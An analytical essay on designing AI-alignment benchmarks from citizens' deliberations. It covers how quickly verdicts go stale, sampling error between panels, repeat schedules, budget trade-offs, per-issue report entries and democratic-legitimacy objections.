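New technology often raises new questions while leaving earlier answers valid. By October 2024, a year after Meta's forum on chatbots, users had started trying AI agents, so the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked participants in the next forum how proactive an agent should be. A verdict on whether chatbots should be predictable by default still applies to chatbots, but it doesn't settle whether an agent may book a flight without asking.

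Organisers can also ask about a change before it happens. In the 2025 forum on AI glasses, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that 74.1% of Indian participants wanted governments to decide how people use the glasses in public, and 71.7% still did when told to imagine a future where the glasses are common. Answers about an imagined future are weak evidence, but a large gap between the two results would suggest that the verdict may not last.

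Hewitt and colleagues left immigration and several other subjects out of their benchmark because they considered the old polls too dated to trust. The 2019 America in One Room poll covered 47 proposals on five subjects (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*). About six years later, the benchmark used nine of them, all on taxes and benefits. If ageing were the only reason for dropping the other 38, about 24% of the remaining verdicts would have gone out of date each year. The true rate is probably lower, because a newer poll had covered climate and energy, and the older proposals on those subjects may have been dropped for that reason. Hewitt and colleagues also judged the old polls by how much the subject had changed, and nobody held a new deliberation on immigration to find out whether the verdict had changed too.

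### What happens to participants' opinions afterwards

Follow-up surveys of participants could be read as evidence that verdicts go out of date very quickly. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the 2019 participants again in July 2020, ten months after the event. On the 26 proposals that had divided the parties most, opinions had moved a long way back towards where they started, and the researchers found no clear lasting effect when they compared participants with a control group. They did not repeat the policy questions in their later surveys, so how opinions stood after a full year is unknown.

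A separate follow-up, three months after the 2022 poll on voting and elections, found more of the change still in place (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *America in One Room*).

| | Before | Just after | Three months later | Share of the shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for restoring the vote to people released after a felony conviction | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
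| Support for ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| Support for auditing a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |

The lab reported only policy changes that were still significant after three months, so the table probably overstates how durable opinions were across the whole questionnaire.

Neither study measures how long a verdict stays current. A deliberative benchmark records what people think just after hearing the arguments. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a later return to old opinions doesn't undermine this, since memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and media. That defence is fair if participants forgot the arguments, but weaker if they had second thoughts, because then the verdict partly reflected the atmosphere of the weekend. Follow-up surveys can't distinguish forgetting from second thoughts, but a new panel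 could help. If its opinions start out the same as the first panel's and change in the same way, the verdict is still current, whatever the original participants now think.

The new panel has to be made up of new people, because deliberation changes participants in ways that last longer than their policy opinions. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 points in the control group and by 28.2 points among those who had deliberated the year before. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* found a smaller effect after the 2021 climate poll. Among people who ranked climate as their most important issue, participants were more likely than the control group to favour a Democratic Congress a year later. Inviting former participants back would save recruitment costs, but they would no longer represent the public.

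### Separating real change from the difference between two panels

Meta's forums come closest to repeating a question with new people. In several of them, Stanford asked whether AI has a positive effect on participants' lives. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the American results from two years, and its companion report gives the Indian ones.

| Share seeing a positive effect | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
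|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| US, 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| India, 2024 | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| India, 2025 | 77.7% | 82.3% |

The American figure after deliberation fell by 7.2 points in two years (the lab's text gives 9.7, which doesn't match its table). With 393 people in the first panel and 319 in the second, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 7.4 points, so this drop may not be real. The figure before deliberation fell by 11.6 points, which is too much to be chance. The panels also spent their weekends on different topics, one on chatbots and the other on glasses.

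In both countries, the result after deliberation changed less than the result before it. Two countries and one question are far too little evidence to show that this is true in general. If it is, considered opinion changes more slowly than surveys suggest, which would be good news for builders.

Panels can differ noticeably even when they are held at the same time. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) held two five-day citizens' juries in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 members and the same programme, witnesses and facilitators. Jurors chose between a fully explained but less accurate AI system, a very accurate one that gave no explanation, and one in between. The juries voted alike on diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys and criminal justice. On recruitment, Manchester split evenly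 between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one. If the Coventry jury had been held in 2022 instead, a builder could easily have reported that public opinion had shifted towards the middle system since 2019.

Real differences between the two cities might explain their results, but they can't explain a similar result from a single area. Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, ran two juries of 17 people in Greater Manchester with the same question and witnesses. All but one of the 34 jurors supported using patient records for research, and the two juries gave very similar reasons. But the details of their conclusions depended on who took part: one jury was more willing to share records widely, and the other wanted patients to have more control.

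The size of the panel determines how large a change has to be before it stands out. For a proposal with about 50% support and n people in each panel, two panels drawn from the same unchanged public will differ by less than

1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ n)

in 95% of cases.

| People in each panel | Difference that chance could produce |
|---|---|
| 18 | 33 points |
| 50 | 20 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 400 | 7 points |
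| 770 | 5 points |

People in small groups influence each other's answers, which widens these margins. In groups of ten, a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers would widen them by about a fifth. Repeating a small assembly will therefore reveal only very large changes on any one proposal. A builder can do better by averaging over many proposals on different topics, or by running two panels at the same time on a few topics to measure how much panels differ when the public hasn't changed.

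These figures are a reason for caution about the most striking claim about how quickly opinion changes. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the work of ten teams that each received $100,000 to test ways of collecting public views on AI. Many of the teams found that opinion changed often, "even day-to-day". Values are unlikely to change overnight, so it is more likely that different people took part each day, or that the same people had no settled opinion and answered differently each time. Thorough deliberation should reduce the second problem but not the first. OpenAI sensibly concludes that a process should be thorough enough to find the values that hardly change and frequent enough to notice when the others do. Participants in one project also wanted repetition, with an average of 85% supporting a clause saying that the chosen policy should be updated regularly.

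Consultations without a fixed sampling method have a harder version of the same problem. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) compares responses to a budget consultation in Austin, Texas, in 2020 and 2021. Opinions on police funding could have shifted between those years because people changed their minds or because different people answered. In a follow-up survey, most respondents with the most extreme opinions said they had formed or strengthened them over the previous one or two years. This is evidence that people changed their minds, though people often misremember what they used to think. A benchmark builder can avoid much of this difficulty by recruiting every panel in the same way.

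### How long a cycle should be

A longer cycle lets a benchmark hold more topics but leaves more of its verdicts out of date. Suppose a builder can deliberate on 12 topics a year, spread evenly over the year, and that a share a of current verdicts goes out of date each year. If the builder repeats each topic every T years, the benchmark holds 12 × T topics, and the average share that is current is

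(1 − (1 − a)^T) ÷ (−T × ln(1 − a))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table assumes that a is 15%. Its last column also assumes that an AI agrees with 80% of current verdicts but only 50% of outdated ones, and that the builder drew one issue per topic at random. It combines the error from having few topics with the error from using old verdicts.

| Each topic repeated every | Topics held | Current on average | Chance the oldest verdict is current | Typical error in the AI's score |
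|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 12 | 11.1 | 85% | 12 points |
| 2 years | 24 | 20.5 | 72% | 10 points |
| 3 years | 36 | 28.5 | 61% | 10 points |
| 5 years | 60 | 41.1 | 44% | 11 points |
| 10 years | 120 | 59.3 | 20% | 16 points |

Moving from a one-year to a three-year cycle adds about 17 current verdicts, and the score becomes more accurate despite the outdated ones. But individual verdicts become less reliable for anyone interested in a single topic. The average chance that a given verdict is current drops from 92% to 79%, and it falls to 61% just before the topic is deliberated again. The benchmark would contain seven or eight outdated verdicts, and nobody would know which ones. If an AI disagreed with the verdict on a tax proposal, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the AI disagreed with the public's current view or the verdict was outdated.

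The best cycle therefore depends on how the verdicts will be used. For an overall score, anything from two to four years works about equally well under these assumptions. A regulator who might act on a single verdict needs a recent one, and could require at least a 70% chance that it is still current. If a verdict has a 15% chance of going out of date each year, deliberations can be a little over two years apart. At 5% they can be seven years apart, and at 30% only one. Verdicts on how AI agents should behave may well go out of date faster than verdicts on caring for parents, in which case using the same cycle for both would waste money on the questions about parents and revisit those about AI agents too rarely.

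The 15% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the rate, and early measurements will be rough. Suppose a builder repeats 12 topics after three years and gets substantially different verdicts on five. That implies a rate of 16% a year, with a 95% range of about 7% to 32%. Some of the five might also have differed if the two panels had met on the same day, which would make the true rate lower.

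### Fixed cycles, repeated cores and triggers

A fixed cycle is the easiest schedule to defend, because nobody can postpone a topic whose result they like or bring forward one whose result they dislike. But it doesn't adjust to events. If a court ruling transforms a subject a month after the deliberation, a three-year cycle leaves the old result in place for almost three years.

A builder can also repeat a small core of topics every year and rotate the rest. With three core topics and the other nine places on a three-year rotation, the benchmark holds 30 topics, of which about 24 are current on average. That is four or five fewer current verdicts than a plain three-year cycle gives, but the builder can measure each year how quickly verdicts go out of date and adjust the cycle accordingly. The core topics have to be chosen at random, because if organisers choose famous controversies on which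 most people made up their minds long ago, verdicts will appear to last longer than they do.

The rotating places can go to new topics drawn at random, with the old ones retired. This estimates the overall score as well as repeating old topics does, adds issues not yet covered, and makes it harder for developers to train for the test. Repeating a topic takes less work, since organisers only have to update the briefing, and it keeps an answer available on that topic.

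Triggered repeats spend money only on topics where something seems to have changed. For changes in facts and technology, the natural trigger is an event such as a new law or a new kind of product, because a survey may miss these changes. Changes in values are less visible, and a yearly survey can help detect them. With 1,000 respondents a year and 36 topics, repeating every topic whose support had moved by more than 4.4 points would produce nearly two false alarms a year, even if opinion never changed. A threshold of six points would reduce that to about one every four years, but would miss smaller real changes. Surveys can also exaggerate changes, as the American answers about AI may have done, and they can miss a change in considered opinion that appears only once people read the new briefing.

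Somebody has to decide whether an event is important enough to repeat the deliberation, and interested parties can try to influence that decision. A developer whose AI disagrees with a verdict has an incentive to argue that the facts have changed. Mehr Demokratie's *How to use citizens' assemblies permanently* lists eight models from an OECD guide, two of which could help limit this discretion. In one, the law requires deliberation before certain kinds of decision, and in the other, people have a right to demand deliberation. A benchmark's organizers could copy both by publishing a list of triggering events in advance and letting a set number of outside petitioners force a repeat.

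It makes sense for most builders to combine a rotation of about three years with a small random core and one or two places a year held back for triggers. Each verdict should be published with an expiry date, so that nobody can choose the date after seeing which AI systems the verdict favours.

Expired verdicts are still worth keeping because a builder needs them to see whether considered opinion on a topic has changed. If opinion has moved towards the position that most AI systems take, the systems themselves are one possible cause.

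### What a standing assembly saves

A permanent body could run such a schedule. Mehr Demokratie argues that permanence makes deliberation cheaper because organisers don't start from scratch each time, but it gives no figures. The saving depends on what is permanent. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a standing council of citizens chooses subjects and hands each one to a separate panel drawn by lot. Paris instead has a standing assembly of 100 residents, who work together over a longer period.

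The Ostbelgien arrangement is the better model for a benchmark. Permanent staff can keep the issue list, recruitment contracts, software and questionnaires, while each topic still gets new members. Keeping the same members would save little beyond the cost of recruiting replacements, and experienced members gradually stop resembling the public they represent. They may be better at questioning experts, which is an advantage when advising a city council.

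Making an assembly permanent doesn't shorten each deliberation. The Brussels citizens' assembly on climate began its fourth cycle this autumn with about 65 residents (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). They first met on 10 October, have further sessions in November and December, and will give the regional government their recommendations in February, so a single theme, responsible digital technology, still takes about four months. Each cycle also has its own theme, so the four cycles don't measure the same question repeatedly. A benchmark that needs 12 topics a year would have to run many such panels at once or use deliberative polls.

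If the same permanent staff write every briefing, results are easier to compare from year to year, but any slant in their work will recur each time, so comparing years won't reveal it. A different group of outside experts could review the briefings in each cycle and might notice the slant.

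## Dividing a budget and reporting what each answer rests on

Whoever runs the deliberations has to split each round's money between assemblies, polls and surveys. Suppose a builder has $3 million and a list of 2,000 questions. An assembly costs $1.5 million and covers one topic, an online poll costs $500,000 and covers four topics, and a survey costs $30,000 and covers 50 proposals. These prices are invented, and the poll price is higher than the earlier estimate because it includes recruitment and a control group.

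### Three ways to spend $3 million

| | Two assemblies | Five polls, 16 surveys | One assembly, two polls, 16 surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3 million | $2.98 million | $2.98 million |
| Topics deliberated | 2 | 20 | 9 |
| Proposals surveyed | None | 800 | 800 |
| Margin of an AI's overall score, verdicts only | No meaningful score | ±12 points | ±18 points |
| Margin with the surveys added | No surveys | ±9 points | ±13 points |
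| Question it answers best | What do people conclude about these two subjects after long study? | How often does an AI agree with considered opinion? | When should an AI take a side? |

The margins are based on the assumptions that the AI agrees with 80% of verdicts, that the builder draws the poll topics at random, and that each topic has five proposals whose results correlate at 0.3. The margins with surveys are also based on an assumed correlation of 0.7 between the AI's survey-based and verdict-based scores. The assembly in the third plan doesn't count towards the score, because the builder picked its topic by hand.

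Two assemblies suit a regulator with two urgent questions, such as whether an AI should report a user who seems to be planning a crime. Members would have time to attach conditions, for example on how certain the AI must be and whom it should tell. But the regulator would learn almost nothing about how the AI handles the other 1,998 questions.

Five polls give the most precise overall score and the best evidence on how well the surveys predict the verdicts. If the observed correlation between survey support and verdicts is 0.7 over 20 topics, the true correlation probably lies between 0.37 and 0.87. With the same observed correlation over the eight poll topics in the third plan, the range would be zero to 0.94, so the builder couldn't tell whether the surveys were useful.

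The 16 surveys cost almost as much as a sixth poll. Buying that poll instead would give a margin of ±11 points, compared with ±9 with the surveys. The sixth poll would be better only if the AI's two sets of scores correlated at less than about 0.42. Eight surveys would do nearly as well as 16 for the overall score, so the main reason to buy all 16 is for answers on individual issues.

Even so, most issues would have no answer. The five polls produce verdicts on 100 proposals. If survey support correlates with verdicts at 0.9, about 300 of the other 700 surveyed proposals would be one-sided enough to answer with at most a 5% risk of naming the wrong majority. At 0.7, only about 60 would be. The benchmark would cover between 8% and 20% of the list. An AI still has to handle the rest somehow, which is a good argument for spending half the budget on an assembly about when an AI should take a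 side. A poll on the same topic would cost $125,000, but its participants would have only a few hours and couldn't draft a rule themselves.

The two polls in the third plan can also help test the assembly's rule. Organisers could ask participants whether an AI should take a side on each of the polls' 40 proposals, then compare the answers with what the rule implies. This would be a weak test, because the 40 proposals count as only about 18 independent cases. With the pass mark suggested earlier for held-out verdicts, a rule that is right in 90% of cases would fail about half the time.

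The choice depends mostly on how much an assembly costs compared with a poll. At the assumed prices, adding an assembly means giving up three polls and more than four points of precision. If an assembly cost $500,000, as some local ones do, it would replace one poll and widen the margin by about a point, so most builders should include an assembly. Cheaper polls also favour the third plan. It could include five polls at $200,000 each, matching the second plan's ±9 points, but only one at $1 million, with a margin of about ±19.

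### Deciding which issues get which kind of answer

A builder can sort the issues on the list by working through four steps in order and stopping at the first that applies:

1. Deliberate directly if a wrong answer could do serious harm and people disagree about the issue. If the money runs out, go straight to step 4.
2. Apply an agreed principle if it has passed a test on held-out verdicts in the same domain, and independent interpreters agree on what it requires.
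3. Use a corrected survey estimate if the chance of naming the wrong majority is below a limit set in advance, such as 5% for ordinary issues and 1% for high-stakes ones.
4. Otherwise, state that no verdict exists.

If surveys and verdicts have a correlation of 0.9, the stricter limit raises the predicted support or opposition required for an issue from 64% to 70%. The table shows the steps applied to four issues, using invented ratings.

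| Issue | Stakes | Disagreement | What is available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should an AI report a user who seems to be planning a crime? | High | High | Budget for one more topic | Deliberate |
| Should a user lend money to a brother who still owes them some? | Moderate | High | A tested principle on family advice | Apply the principle |
| Should the US build much more solar power? | Moderate | Low | A survey that predicts verdicts well | Corrected estimate |
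| Is golf a sport? | Low | High | Nothing | No verdict |

Principles come before survey estimates because a group has discussed and approved them. If a principle and an estimate conflict, at least one is wrong, and the issue is a good candidate for the next deliberation.

A close match with survey answers isn't enough to justify using a model's predictions in step 3, because Jang and colleagues found that resembling a population is a separate property from changing the way a deliberating panel does.

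The issues in step 1 are hand-picked. If the builder used six of the 20 poll topics for these issues and left those six out of the overall score, the score's margin would widen from about 9 points to 10.

### What an AI should do without a verdict

On contested political questions, developers usually default to balance. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic trains Claude to treat competing views with equal depth and engagement. In an earlier version of its rules, OpenAI told its models to assume an objective point of view, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

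But *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that some position-taking is unavoidable on every political topic, and that even doing nothing favours a side. An AI that declines to help a user get round an absurd rule helps to keep the rule in force. An AI that gives two views equal space treats them as equally deserving, and leaves out anyone who holds a third. The paper still describes neutrality as desirable, and explores ways to approximate it in different contexts.

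*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) offers a measurable approximation of neutrality by defining the most neutral reply as the one with the highest equal approval from both sides. A reply that 70% of each side approves of would be more neutral than one with 90% approval from one side and 40% from the other. Replies that included both sides' arguments most often scored highest. Equal approval is a sensible default for party politics, though an AI could also win it by leaving out a fact that one side dislikes. It doesn't suit most personal questions, such as family dilemmas, because there aren't two camps to survey.

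Where no verdict exists, a reasonable default is for an AI to get the facts right, set out the main considerations, and avoid suggesting that the public supports any answer. If the user asks for a recommendation, the AI can give one and say that other people would disagree. On a personal decision, it should start from what the user cares about. If a mistake would be hard to undo, it should say so before recommending anything.

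Evaluators shouldn't score the AI's position on these issues, but they can check whether its replies were accurate, omitted an important argument or hid a leaning. They should also record who chose the default, which was the developer unless a group has deliberated on when an AI should take a side.

### Whether a predicted verdict has any authority

One objection to filling gaps with estimates is that a predicted verdict has no democratic authority, because nobody reached it. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) raises a related concern about simulated populations. Officials and residents often lack the technical knowledge to question a simulation, so its output replaces their judgment instead of informing it. Asking a community to review the results afterwards is only token participation unless the community also helps design the scenarios and choose which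 outcomes to measure.

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) makes a more radical objection, which applies to real verdicts too. Lafont argues against giving small panels the power to decide on the public's behalf. Supporters value a panel because it mirrors the population and because deliberation filters out uninformed opinions. Lafont replies that these two aims conflict. Members resemble the public when they arrive, but if deliberation works, many leave with different opinions, and presenting these as the people's voice is "usurpation". Supporters could defend the panel on the quality of its judgments alone, but then they would have no reason to insist on a representative sample, since adding foreign experts or excluding biased people might improve the judgments further.

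Panel members also disagree with each other. If a panel splits 60 to 40, both sides have heard the same evidence, so someone who wasn't there can't assume they would have joined the majority. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls it "politically blind deference" to accept a decision without any reason to expect that it matches what one would decide on reflection.

This seems too strong for one-sided verdicts. If 90% of a representative panel agrees, a person who knows nothing else about the issue has good reason to expect to side with the 90%. Lafont accepts a similar point from the political theorist Robert Goodin, that people are not deferring blindly if they defer to majority rule because it gives them the best chance of getting their way. But people usually know something about their own values, and someone with strong religious convictions may have good reason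 to expect to be in the other 10%.

Lafont also describes a referendum in which a proposal gets 80% of the vote instead of 65% because people with no opinion follow a panel's recommendation. The result exaggerates public support and makes it harder for opponents to keep arguing. An AI that argued for every majority verdict in millions of conversations could have the same effect.

Predictions are also weaker on this account because they come without reasons. In Lafont's example, a majority approves of editing the genes of human embryos. It might approve because it thinks the procedure is harmless, or because it thinks the benefits outweigh serious risks, and a person who accepts the decision has to know which to work out what else follows from it. A panel can explain its reasons, but someone given only a forecast of 62% support has no way to find them out.

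### Deliberation run by AI companies

A real verdict also has less authority if the company being judged controlled the process. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024, *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*). *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) treats Meta's forums and Anthropic's 2023 exercise on public principles as promising first steps.

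Critics object that the companies decide what happens next. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the public's 2023 principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. In January 2026, Anthropic published a 79-page constitution for Claude that, according to Abiri, does not mention the exercise. Abiri credits the company with being open about its intentions, but argues that this openness does not give it democratic authorisation.

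OpenAI kept similar control over its 2025 project. It chose the requests that participants judged, and after internal review it adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change rules higher in its hierarchy. It also lists legitimacy among the project's limitations, because people may find the automated parts of the process hard to interpret.

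A benchmark needs a few hundred representative people per panel, and an independent organiser can recruit them without a platform. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues that only the big AI platforms have enough users to hold a global consultation quickly. That is a practical reason to involve the companies, but a benchmark doesn't need so many people.

A benchmark's independence matters more than its reach. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) discuss proposals to slow AI development and argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival if developers hire them and set the risk thresholds they use. A rival has equally little reason to trust a benchmark's verdicts if a developer hired the organisers and chose the questions. Developers can still help pay for a benchmark if an independent body controls the money, the issue list and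 publication.

### Using the benchmark as a check

A builder can answer both Lafont and the objection about predictions by saying that the benchmark is a check on AI systems and that nobody has to obey its verdicts. If an AI's answers differ from a verdict, that only gives people a reason to ask the developer for an explanation.

Lafont supports several uses of panels that fit this description. If a panel disagrees with majority opinion, a minority can use the result to reopen the debate. If the panel and the majority agree with each other but not with government policy, citizens have a reason to scrutinise the government. If the public has no opinion yet, a panel can draw attention to what is at stake. The second use is the easiest to apply to AI. When survey respondents and deliberative panels favour one position and most AI systems argue for another, the developers should explain the difference.

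This reply works only while the panels' verdicts have limited consequences. If a regulator required 80% agreement before a developer could sell an AI, or a developer trained its AI to match every verdict, the panels would in effect decide what millions of users hear, and Lafont's objection would apply in full. A developer whose AI scores poorly should therefore have to explain the gap between its answers and the verdicts, but not to close it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest paying particular attention to gaps that would benefit the developer financially.

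The reply is weaker for predicted verdicts, because prediction errors are concentrated among the apparent disagreements. Suppose a builder answers 300 issues from corrected surveys, with a correlation of 0.9 and no more than a 5% risk of error on each. Most of the risks are far below 5%, so only three or four answers would be wrong. If an AI actually agrees with considered opinion on 270 of the 300, the benchmark would show about 33 disagreements, about three of them caused by prediction errors. The error rate would therefore be about 1% across all the answers but about 10% among the disagreements, which are the cases people would act on. A predicted verdict is good enough to justify an inquiry, but a developer who disputes it should be able to ask for a real deliberation before a regulator acts.

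A check also needs people who will use it. Lafont relies on campaigners and civil society groups to take a panel's findings to the press, the courts and politicians. A benchmark that only developers read would put little pressure on them.

### A report entry for one issue

Publishing an entry for each issue lets outsiders see what the answer is based on. The invented example below is for a corrected estimate, because readers could most easily mistake that kind of answer for a real verdict.

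| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | "An AI should give its own view on a political question only if the user asks for it." |
| Type | How an AI should behave |
| Source of the answer | Corrected survey estimate. No group has deliberated on this proposal. |
| Answer | 65% support (71% in the survey, lowered by 6 points) |
| Error range | 48% to 82%, with a 4% chance that most deliberators would oppose it |
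| Date | Survey in May 2026, deliberations in June 2026, expires in June 2029 |
| Panel | 2,000 US adults surveyed online; five polls of 400 people, covering 20 other topics, for the correction |
| Who chose the question | An independent body wrote the list and drew the proposal by lottery |
| Who paid | A fund with contributions from four AI developers, none of which saw the questions in advance |
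| Use of AI | Software managed the speaking queue; people wrote the briefings and answered questions |
| Who can contest it | Anyone, within 60 days; a developer or 500 petitioners can demand a deliberation |

The error range extends slightly below 50% even though the chance of a wrong majority is only 4%, because the range covers errors in both directions and only an overestimate of support could reverse the majority.

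Other kinds of answer need different details. The entry for a direct verdict should link to the briefing, the full distribution of ratings and the reasons participants gave on each side. The entry for a principle should quote the text the group approved, and report how the principle performed on held-out verdicts and whether the interpreters agreed. An issue without a verdict should also have an entry, explaining why it has no verdict and describing the default that evaluators applied.

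People need to understand an answer to contest it effectively. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* calls for results in plain language, a clear account of what the model can't capture, and a formal opportunity to challenge the interpretation before anyone uses the results to recommend a policy. These requirements also suit any predicted verdict.

### Signs of an overstated benchmark

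An evaluator should be suspicious of a benchmark with any of these features:

- The coverage figure mixes verdicts with estimates. A builder could advertise the plan with five polls as covering 800 issues, although groups deliberated on only 100 proposals.
- Every issue has an answer. On a list of 2,000, this almost certainly means that the builder accepted weak proxies.
- The margin of error reflects only the number of participants and ignores the number of topics.
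- The summary refers to "the public" or "human values", but all the participants came from one country. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by limiting their conclusions to the US.
- The entries have no expiry dates, or the builder set the dates after seeing the AI systems' scores.
- A developer chose the questions, could block publication, or is the only party that can demand a correction.
- The builder treats a statistical association as approval. The abstract of *DeliberationBench* moves from a positive association with past polls to "broadly epistemically desirable effects", although its authors acknowledge later that AI systems may change people's minds in very different ways from deliberation.
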